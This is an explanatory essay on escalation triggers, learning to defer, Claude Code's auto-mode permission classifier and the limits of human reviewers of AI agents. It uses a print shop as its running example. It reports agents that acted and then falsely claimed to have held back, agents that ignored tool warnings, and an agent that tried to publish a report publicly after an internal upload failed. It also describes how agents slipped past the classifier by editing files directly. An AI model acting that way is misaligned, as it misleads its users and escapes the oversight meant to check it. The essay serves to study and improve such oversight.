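Both forms need somebody to name the category in advance. Anthropic can route biology requests because it decided that biology was dangerous and trained a classifier to recognise it. The print shop can route news of a death only after somebody has thought to include bereavement as a category. Even then, if the family never replies, the assistant has nothing to classify and the third reminder still goes out. Routing therefore helps little with emergent requirements until somebody has learned of them from experience.

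The fallback model also has to be safe for the particular case. A weaker model is a sensible choice when the danger is that the user will learn too much, but not when the danger is a mistake by the model. Suppose an assistant is about to delete a folder and it is unclear whether the owner has agreed. A less capable model would have the same information and may be more likely to misinterpret the owner's email. The fallback can also be unavailable. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, for example, Anthropic's system returns a refusal to the developer, whose software then has to handle it.

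Switching models in the middle of a task can cause further problems. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of the tasks it was given. These results suggest that a user who starts a long task with Fable 5 can't count on its usual results. They don't show that switching itself does harm, because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder.

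If a classifier fires while the first model is writing an instruction to another program, the instruction may be left incomplete and unusable. When several agents work on one job, only the agent with the flagged request switches to the fallback model. The others stay on Fable 5, so quality may vary across the job.

Anthropic's classifiers check files, web pages and connected accounts as well as messages, so something the user never typed can also trigger a switch. Suppose a university asks the print shop to produce posters for a virology conference. The assistant opens the artwork, a classifier flags the text, and the weaker model takes over the rest of the conversation, including a complicated, unrelated price quotation. If the owner has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the owner can decide whether the weaker model should finish the quotation.

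## Escalation: when a system should stop and ask

If the owner of the print shop ordered extra paper by telephone, neither the assistant nor a more capable model will find the order in the shop's records. The owner can confirm it in a minute if the assistant stops and asks. But something has to trigger that pause, and there is a serious argument that no trigger can work for requirements that nobody could write down.

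### The trigger objection

The argument has three premises:

1. A fallback acts only when its trigger sends it a case.
2. People choose the trigger before deployment.
3. A trigger that recognises violations of a requirement must contain a specification of that requirement.

Escalation can't cover emergent requirements, because nobody can specify them before deployment and so no trigger can recognise violations of them. In the print shop, the assistant would ask about the third reminder to the dead customer's family only if somebody had already told it to look out for deaths, in which case the owner could have written a rule instead.

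The first premise is true almost by definition. Even in the bookkeeper's Friday check of paid bills, a bill's selection for the sample triggers its review.

The second claim is mostly true. The owner can add a trigger after an incident, but that only protects later families. A language model that reads each case and decides whether to ask is more flexible, because nobody has to list the triggers in advance, but its training and instructions still date from before the case.

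A test in *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) supports the objection. A coding agent could write to a file only if a series of gates all passed. A model from another company wrote 124 new test cases blind, and 79 of them contained a fault that the gates should have stopped. The gates let 35 of the 79 through. An alternative that added up risk scores also let 35 through, even after tuning. Zabolotnii writes that "a missing detector is invisible to every decision rule". The cases were synthetic, so the result doesn't estimate how often faults would get through in real use, but it does show that a better decision rule can't make up for a missing trigger.

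The third premise is true as worded, but it is too weak to establish the conclusion, because a useful trigger doesn't have to recognise violations. It can pick out cases in which violations are more common or would do more damage, and leave a person to judge whether there is one. Koch's rule that somebody must approve purchases above €5,000 works this way. So escalation can cover some unspecified requirements, but it will still miss any violation that looks like ordinary business in every respect the triggers measure.

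### Triggers that need no definition of harm

Six kinds of trigger require no knowledge of what a violation would look like.

| Trigger | Example in the print shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Permanently deleting a folder | Harm that builds up from steps the owner could undo one at a time |
| Size of effect | A payment above $2,000 | Small actions with serious consequences, and large payments split into small ones |
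| Novelty | The first payment to a new bank account | Familiar-looking cases in which the circumstances have changed |
| Uncertainty | An email that could be from either of two customers with the same name | Confident mistakes |
| Complaint | An angry reply to a reminder | The first victim, and any harm that nobody notices or reports |
| Random selection | One email in 50, whatever it contains | Violations in the other 49 |

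Most of these would not stop the third reminder. It costs nothing to send and looks like hundreds of earlier reminders, and the assistant has no reason to be unsure about it. Sending it is irreversible, but so is sending any email, and an assistant that needed approval for every email would be of little use to its owner.

Complaints are useful because the person complaining supplies the judgement nobody had written down. The family can object to the reminder without knowing any of the shop's rules. But the customer threatened with debt collection doesn't know that a comparable customer got a friendly note, and a firm whose launch date leaked to a competitor may never find out how. Complaints also come after the harm, so they work better when the shop can undo it, as when it refunds a payment.

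Random selection is the only one of the six that gives every case some chance of a second look, whatever is wrong with it. If a person examines a share *s* of cases and always recognises the problem, the chance of finding at least one of *k* violations is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If one email in 50 is randomly selected for review, *s* is 2%. The chance that at least one violation has been selected is about 64% after 50 violations and reaches 95% only after about 150. Random selection will therefore find a recurring problem eventually but will hardly ever stop a rare one in time.

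A developer can combine triggers. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes ten classes of trigger, including a policy that requires a person's decision, an agent's declaration that it is uncertain, and an exhausted budget. But combining triggers doesn't help if they all depend on the same incomplete record. If nothing in the shop's files suggests that the customer has died, only the random sample or the family's complaint will bring the case to the owner.

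### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes somebody's time, so the owner needs a way to decide which ones are worth asking. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can name a character or reject it and leave it for a person.

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong action and *c* the cost of asking. Acting without asking costs *pC* on average. If the person always gives the right answer, asking costs *c*. The system should therefore ask when

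pC > c, which means p > c/C

If a wrong payment causes a loss of 100 units and asking a question causes a loss *c* of 2, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. For an action that could cause a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Any loss from waiting adds to *c*, so the threshold is higher for a bill due tonight than for one due in two weeks.

People don't always give the right answer. Suppose the person who decides catches only a share *h* of the errors. The average costs are then

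acting: pC

asking: c + (1 − h)pC

and asking is worthwhile when

p > c/(hC)

With the same costs, if the owner catches only half the errors, the threshold for asking rises from 2% to 4%. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the threshold would be about 15%. If the owner caught 2% of errors or fewer, asking would never be worthwhile, even about an action that was certain to be wrong.

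So the less reliable the person is, the less often the system should ask and the more errors go ahead unreviewed. The threshold rises further if the person also refuses good actions. If the owner who catches half the errors also refuses 5% of good payments, at a cost of 10 units each, the threshold rises from 4% to about 5%.

Chow's rule needs an estimate of *p*, which the system lacks for an emergent requirement. Third reminders are nearly always fine, so any estimate based on past reminders will be close to zero, even for the dead customer's family, where the reminder is certainly wrong. The rule works well for risks the system can estimate, but it doesn't help find other risks.

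### Learning when to defer to a person

The share *h* also varies from case to case. The print shop's bookkeeper may spot nearly every forged invoice but not know which artwork files the shop still needs. *Learning to defer* means training a system to make decisions and to choose which ones to leave to a particular person, based on how well that person is likely to do on them.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) developed the approach in *Predict Responsibly*. During training, the system is penalized for its own error if it decides a case, and for the person's error, plus an optional extra penalty, if it passes the case on. They tested it on data about reoffending and patients' health, with simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent. Systems that accounted for the decision-maker's weaknesses could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased than systems that rejected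 the cases that were difficult for them.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) starts from the ideal rule, which is to pass a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the model. If the assistant is 90% likely to be right about an invoice and the bookkeeper 95%, the bookkeeper should decide, even though the assistant is fairly confident. If the assistant is 60% likely to be right about a file and the bookkeeper 50%, the assistant should decide despite its low confidence, as long as those are the only two choices. Mozannar and Sontag devised a training objective that leads to this rule given enough data. It did better than earlier methods in an image-recognition test with a simulated expert who knew some categories perfectly and guessed at the rest.

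Both methods need records of what the person decided in similar cases and whether those decisions were right. No such records exist for a requirement that nobody has encountered before.

### Confidence in unfamiliar cases

*Conformal* methods use a model's confidence to decide when to ask for help, with a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied one to household robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In one example, a robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. Its language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability, and the system keeps every step whose probability is above a threshold. If only one step is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

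The developer sets the threshold from solved examples, using the same kind of counting that Ray uses for gates. With 99 examples and a 5% target, the developer sorts the probabilities the model gave to the correct steps and takes the fifth lowest as the threshold. In new cases like the examples, the steps the system keeps will then include the correct one at least 95% of the time on average. In simulated and real tests, robots using this method succeeded at close to the rate their developers had chosen and needed less help than with simpler methods.

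The guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly and that new cases resemble the examples. The second assumption fails when a situation is unfamiliar, and the model's confidence may still be high. Confidence measures how strongly the evidence favours one known answer over the others, not how much experience the model has with that kind of case.

Suppose a simple fraud check was trained on data from suppliers who had dealt with the shop for up to ten years. Each year adds 0.5 to the log-odds that an invoice is genuine, so after ten years the log-odds are 5, a probability of 99.3%. For a supplier who has dealt with the shop for 20 years, the check extends the same pattern and gives 99.995%. If thieves take over that supplier's email account and send a false invoice, the check will give it a higher probability of being genuine than any invoice it was trained on, even though the case is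 unlike any of them.

### How often agents ask unprompted

Agents sometimes stop to ask questions without being made to. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people use its programming assistant, Claude Code. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, quotes the study as finding that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. These figures don't show whether the questions came at the right moments, or how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't.

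*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to act and when to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent has everything it needs to go ahead. The other version contains one change, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records, that means the agent should refuse or ask instead. An agent that always acts or always asks gets no pair right.

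The best of the 17 models handled 59.5% of pairs correctly. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped properly on only 59.1% of the tasks they shouldn't have completed. They were no better at stopping when a task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than when it only required a report. They did best when they lacked the right tool and worst when the evidence conflicted.

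On some tasks, the warning signs appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent received the warning from one of its tools and went ahead anyway. The trigger objection doesn't explain these failures, because the agent had the information.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action first and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong, leaving them to discover that the job was unfinished.

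*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared how models judge an action with what they do when they carry out the task. Ten models first looked at proposed actions and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then received some of the same situations as tasks, with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when carrying out the tasks, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be reasonable, because the models weren't shown the proposed action in the second test and could choose a milder one that needed no permission. Even so, a developer can't find out how often an agent will ask during a task by having it judge proposed actions.

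The features that might trigger escalation affected the models unevenly. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most models. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs that tested stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

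There is also no clear standard for when an agent should ask. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 situations and all agreed on only 79. Models have much less trouble when the rules are stated, and three of those Pochampally tested followed explicit written policies with at least 97% accuracy. But in ordinary use, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), people rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. A benchmark that writes the permitted scope into the instructions mostly tests whether the agent can match an action to the text.

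Asking more often isn't enough to do well. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides gaps in programming and database tasks that the agent can find only by exploring. Its main score combines precision *P*, the share of questions that concern a real gap, with recall *R*, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

2PR/(P + R)

An agent that asks ten questions and finds four of the five gaps in its information has a precision of 40%, a recall of 80% and a score of 53%. Every leading model did much worse when it had to ask for missing information than when it had all the information from the start. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score improved its questions and its success at the tasks, and the gains carried over between the two fields.

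An agent can also stop too late or too early after something breaks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) calls these errors *over-persistence* and *premature handoff*. If the bank's payment service is down all day, an assistant that retries 40 times is over-persistent. If the service fails for ten seconds and the assistant immediately passes the job to the owner, the handoff is premature.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

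Since agents are unreliable at deciding when to ask, a developer can give the decision to a separate program. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish three gaps that should stop an agent before its next action:

- **Specification.** A detail that the action requires is missing, such as which of two customers to invoice.
- **Verification.** The agent can't confirm something it depends on, such as whether an earlier payment went through.
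- **Authority.** The user hasn't approved this particular commitment.

They built a program that checks for all three before each action, using a separate model to check authority. Across 120 hazardous scenarios, seven models with no policy about pausing held back in 50.8% to 80% of cases. With the program, the figure rose to between 87.5% and 91%.

Instructing the models to pause had mixed results. GPT-4o became much better at stopping, but it carried out only 1 of the 24 tasks that the user had clearly authorised (4.2%), down from 19 (79.2%). With the checking program instead of the instruction, it carried out 22 (91.7%). This is a small sample, and the hazardous scenarios were built around the same three gaps that the program checks for. The experiment therefore shows that enforcing a known trigger works better than asking a model to remember it, but it doesn't show how well the program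 would handle other kinds of problems.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode takes most permission decisions away from both the user and the agent. Fixed rules allow edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything. Everything else goes to a classifier, which runs a fast filter first and then a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flags.

Users can add rules for commands they always want to allow, but auto mode suspends rules that are too broad. For example, a rule that allows every Python command would let the agent run almost anything without a check.

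The instructions for both stages of the classifier contain more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending it outside the company or disabling security logs.

The user hears about blocked actions only after three in a row or 20 in a session, unless the agent asks sooner. Most blocks therefore don't lead to escalation, and after a false alarm the agent usually makes one more attempt instead of waiting for the user.

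The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. The drawback is that if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

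#### Why consent was the hard part

Many of the worst actions an agent can take are ones that users sometimes want. A user may ask an agent to delete a database, so a classifier that blocked every deletion would be useless. The classifier has to determine whether the user's words authorize the specific action and its consequences.

Under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job could belong to someone else. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction to fix it.

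Even so, the misses came mostly from the classifier reading too much into something the user had said, or treating approval of one action as approval of the next. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version that gained more than it lost. Asking the user would often resolve the doubt, but auto mode is meant to ask fewer questions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when it lacks context about the user's systems or when the user's intention is ambiguous.

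#### What the slower check gains and loses

According to figures Anthropic published in March 2026, adding the slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real actions that had gone too far. With so few actions, the true miss rate with the slower check could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The increase is probably not an accident of the small sample, because the miss rate also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

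Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the slower check avoids about 809 false alarms but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile if the missed action does less harm than 809 unnecessary retries, but not if it deletes the company's customer records. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

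### The independent test with 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts about managing software systems. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent should act on, how far the effects could reach or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

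This is so much higher than 17% mainly because Ji and colleagues chose only ambiguous cases. A miss rate is an average over a particular set of harmful actions, so it depends on the mix. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of blatant harms and 70% of ambiguous ones. Its miss rate is 18% on a set that is four-fifths blatant and one-fifth ambiguous, and 70% on a set that is entirely ambiguous. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload and see no contradiction.

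Another reason is that the 81% covers all of auto mode, including actions the classifier never examined. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project, which the fixed rules allow. When the command for a task wasn't available, agents often edited the underlying file instead and got the same result. On tasks that involved cleaning up old files, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions. An October paper, *Shall We Approve?* (2026), still describes permitted file operations inside the working directory as skipping the classifier.

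Of the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than blocking actions at random. Changing the threshold is unlikely to fix that. The classifier needs information about what the user meant, which in many of these cases only the user can give.

The benchmark used fixed answers about which actions were authorised. Given how often Pochampally's annotators disagreed about similar questions, some of the misses may be debatable. Since the test in April, Anthropic has also given the classifier more context, such as whether an upload's destination is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, revealed weaknesses, further changes reduced the miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. This figure isn't comparable with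 the 81% or the 17%, because the attacks were deliberately malicious, while the other two tests involved agents trying to be helpful.

### While the system waits

The system needs a safe state to stay in while it waits for an answer. For the $4,100 paper bill, this is simple, because the money stays in the bank. In a longer task, the only safe point to wait may come early. An agent changing a flight can wait safely while the old booking still exists, but after cancelling it, any delay may leave the traveller without a seat. The agent therefore has to check the whole plan, and ask any questions, before the first step it can't undo.

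Doing nothing isn't always safe either. A self-driving van that is unsure what to do on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane and wait for instructions. Its designers have to give it a manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe, such as pulling over. They can usually choose the manoeuvre before deployment, even for situations they haven't foreseen, because it depends much more on what the van is doing than on why it needs help.

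In Sato's proposal, a trigger puts the session into a pending state, in which a controller outside the agent prevents the agent from changing anything until a person decides. The controller contacts a list of people in order, and they can approve the action, approve it with conditions, redirect the agent, end the task or postpone the decision. The print shop's owner might approve the usual $1,200 and hold back the rest until the paper arrives. If nobody on the list answers in time, the controller suspends or ends the session.

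Zabolotnii adds that silence should never count as approval. If it did, a fraudster could send a false invoice on Friday evening and collect the money before anyone returned on Monday. A check that produces no result should also block the action, because the system can't assume the action would have passed. Approval should apply only to what the person saw. If the supplier sends a corrected invoice with different bank details while the owner is deciding, approval of the first version shouldn't release payment for the second.

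Blocking by default lets outsiders cause delays. Sato lists the pending state as a possible target for denial-of-service attacks. Someone who discovers that unusual invoices trigger a pause could send the print shop dozens of them. The developer can limit the damage by holding only the doubtful payments and letting the assistant continue its other work.

The hardest cases come when both acting and waiting cause harm, such as a bill due tonight from a supplier who stops deliveries over late payment. The owner can prepare by authorising a smaller step in advance. For instance, the assistant could pay a regular supplier the usual monthly amount, to the bank account already on file, if the owner hasn't answered an hour before the deadline. The shop would then risk at most $1,200 on a false invoice, and a genuine supplier would have a normal month's payment while the owner looked into the rest.

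## Human review: what reviewers catch and miss

Holding the $4,100 paper bill protects the print shop only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. How well human review works depends on when a case reaches a reviewer, what the reviewer can see, and whether anyone acts on what the reviewer finds.

### Four kinds of review

**Approval** comes before the action. The bookkeeper opens the bill, and the bank sends no money until she agrees. Approval can prevent a harm completely, but it delays every case it covers, including the harmless ones.

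**Interruption** happens while the system is working. For example, the owner watches the assistant start sending forty reminders and stops it after the third because the tone is wrong. This works only if somebody is watching, notices the problem in time, and can stop the system without causing new problems. Stopping a batch of payments halfway, for instance, leaves some suppliers unpaid.

**Inspection** happens after the system has acted. Reviewers have time to compare many cases, so they might notice that two similar customers got very different letters, but they can't recall an email that has already been sent.

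An **appeal** starts with the person affected, as when a customer threatened with debt collection asks someone at the shop to review the case. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Appeals bring in facts the system never had, but they mostly correct false alarms, such as a wrongly blocked order, because a fraudster whose invoice the assistant paid has no reason to complain.

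*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common set of terms for the people who oversee a system. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These correspond roughly to approval, interruption and inspection. The set has no term for appeal, because the person who appeals usually doesn't work for whoever runs the system.

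### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. If the bookkeeper sees only "Pay $4,100 to paper supplier?", she lacks information. If she has 200 such questions to answer before lunch, she lacks time. A temporary worker who has never seen this supplier's invoices lacks competence. And if the owner has told the bookkeeper never to delay a supplier's payment, she lacks the authority to refuse, even if she spots the forged bank details.

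According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), reviewers are usually either experts in the field, who can judge whether an output is right, or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The bookkeeper is an expert in the field, while the assistant's developer, who knows that it tends to read too much into vague instructions, is closer to an oversight expert. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a review of earlier research, adds that the reviewer's motivation and surroundings matter as well as the system's design.

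Weaknesses at different stages multiply. Suppose the bookkeeper looks closely at 80% of forged bills, recognises 80% of the forgeries she looks at, and gets her way 80% of the time when she objects. The shop then stops

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

of them, although each stage on its own sounds fairly reliable.

### The case for people

People can recognise a harm that no rule covers. Suppose a print shop's AI assistant has a record of a customer's unpaid order for business cards and knows nothing else about the situation. The bookkeeper went to school with the customer's daughter and has heard about a death in the family, so she knows without a bereavement rule that the shop shouldn't send a third reminder.

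As with the telephone order for paper, her advantage is knowing something the system has no record of. A stranger who approves reminders for a hundred shops would know no more about the funeral than the assistant does, which is a reason for the reviewer to be someone who knows the business and its customers.

People can also take responsibility. A family can demand an explanation from the owner, and a court can make the owner pay damages. "Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI" describes two conditions for this responsibility. *Tracking* means the system's behaviour responds to a person's reasons. *Tracing* means somebody can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood and could influence it.

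A bookkeeper's name on an approval form doesn't satisfy the second condition if she had three seconds to decide and no access to the invoice. Blaming her would do little to prevent the next mistake, and the owner who gave her 200 bills to approve before lunch may be more responsible than she is. The law doesn't always settle who is responsible either. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but doesn't settle how responsibility is divided when a doctor and an AI system reach a diagnosis together.

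### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic published its test of reviewers in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. For the test, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

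The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Chance explains very little of this gap, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode.

The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Under Chow's rule, with the same costs as for a wrong payment, a reviewer who catches 5% of errors is worth asking only when the action has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

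Habit probably explains the fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### Single commands and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most of these commands are probably safe, but says such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. The test with the planted command is much better evidence, because every tester should have refused that command.

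Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes all the intended work before it starts, and it requires one decision where separate prompts might require fifty. If the print shop's assistant wrote "I will send third reminders to these nine customers", the owner might well notice the dead customer's name. Nine separate requests to send an email would give the owner more chances to notice it, but also more chances to click without reading.

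The 39% does not measure how many of the dangers in plans users catch, because a user can also reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach. Anthropic reports no test with a dangerous step planted in a plan. Approving a plan also doesn't cover what the agent does when the plan goes wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a user who had approved a plan to upload the report internally would have had no reason to expect Claude to try publishing it.

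Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users may never be asked to review a dangerous command.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model also graded the harm, and the sample came only from accounts that had agreed to let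 Anthropic use their data.

### How far the test applies

Anthropic paid for the study, sells the product that did better, and used the result to justify a change to that product. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which makes the result more credible, but a replication by someone with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

The testers were also working on somebody else's project. A developer usually knows which database holds the customer records and has a lot to lose if it disappears. A tester in an artificial environment knows less, has less to lose, and might reasonably assume that nothing there matters. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% figure probably understates how many such commands developers would catch in systems they care about, though the study can't show by how much.

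The dangers in the test were also of a known kind. Anthropic designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible commands, and the test used clearly dangerous ones. It included nothing like the reminder to the dead customer's family, where a person might know something the classifier doesn't. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on ambiguous requests, it missed 81% of unauthorised actions, but no human reviewers took part, so the two studies don't show whether people or the classifier would do better on such cases.

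The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a program that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier measurements suggest that its classifier rarely raises false alarms, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by employees. But as Willison points out, auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands (116). The testers stopped only six of those.

Even allowing for these objections, 13.6% is not a good result. The test is strong evidence against relying on people to answer repeated yes-or-no prompts about single commands while they are trying to get something else done. It is much weaker evidence about how well a bookkeeper would do when focused on one unusual invoice and able to phone someone to check it.

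### Automation bias

Part of the problem may be *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two effects. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. If the fraud check doesn't flag an invoice, the bookkeeper may not look at the bank details. If it marks a genuine invoice as fraudulent, she may cancel the payment even though she has the delivery note.

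Evidence that people defer too readily to automated systems is much older than language models. "Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI" cites a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system gave them a wrong answer. The effect's size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. "What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?" describes this bias as most dangerous when people are short of time, the work is mentally demanding, and the system appears authoritative.

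A legal commentary published by Mondaq argues that automation bias is a predictable response to a reliable system. If a system is right 99.7% of the time, so is a reviewer who approves everything. Checking each case carefully takes her minutes and usually finds nothing, and her colleagues may start to think she holds things up.

Better systems can therefore make reviewers worse, although the combined result may still improve. Suppose a system is wrong in 3% of cases and an alert reviewer catches half of its errors, so errors get through in 1.5% of cases. If the system improves and is wrong in only 0.3% of cases, but the reviewer becomes so complacent that she catches only a tenth of the errors, they get through in 0.27% of cases. The shop is now safer, but the reviewer contributes almost nothing, and the owner shouldn't count on her in cases the system handles badly.

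The Mondaq commentary dismisses memos telling people to "review carefully" as theatre. It recommends checking a random sample outside the normal queue, auditing for cases where the system was right for the wrong reason, and making it normal to stop a process that looks even slightly wrong. The "International AI Safety Report" suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how well a system performs.

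Most of these are proposals that have not been shown to work. The print shop could at least use Anthropic's method to measure its own problem. If the owner occasionally slipped a harmless test forgery into the bookkeeper's pile, the shop would gradually learn how many she catches, and she would have a reason to keep looking.

### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that people and AI systems together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Their analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two in combination. The combinations did not necessarily do worse than people alone, since in many cases the AI system was the better one.

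According to MIT Sloan's (2024) summary of the results, human-AI combinations often fell short on decisions but showed promise on creative work. They also did better on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI system.

A little arithmetic shows why that last condition might matter. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI system gets right, *f* the share of its errors that a reviewer fixes, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Together they get

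a(1 − w) + (1 − a)f

of cases right. Suppose the bookkeeper fixes half of the assistant's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. If the assistant is right about 70% of invoices, review raises accuracy to 81.5%. If the assistant is right about 95%, the same review lowers accuracy to about 92.8%, because there are so many more correct answers for her to spoil than errors to fix.

Review can still be worthwhile when it makes the shop wrong more often, because some mistakes do less harm than others. If the bookkeeper holds a good payment for a day while she calls the supplier, the shop loses far less than if it sends $4,100 to a thief. The experiments also mainly concern people who receive an AI system's answer and then decide for themselves, which is not quite the same as approving an action that an agent proposes. Even so, the results support learning to defer and are a reason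 not to assume that adding a person always helps.

### Laws that require a human reviewer

Many laws and official policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require such oversight in government and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. In his view, the policies are worse than useless because they give a false sense of security and help governments justify algorithms they shouldn't use. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

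Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say before the agency could go ahead. The argument depends on how badly reviewers perform, which varies a great deal between tasks, but an agency would find it hard to defend a reviewer who catches 13.6% of clear dangers.

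Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is one of the most detailed requirements for human oversight. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate to the case, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
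- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

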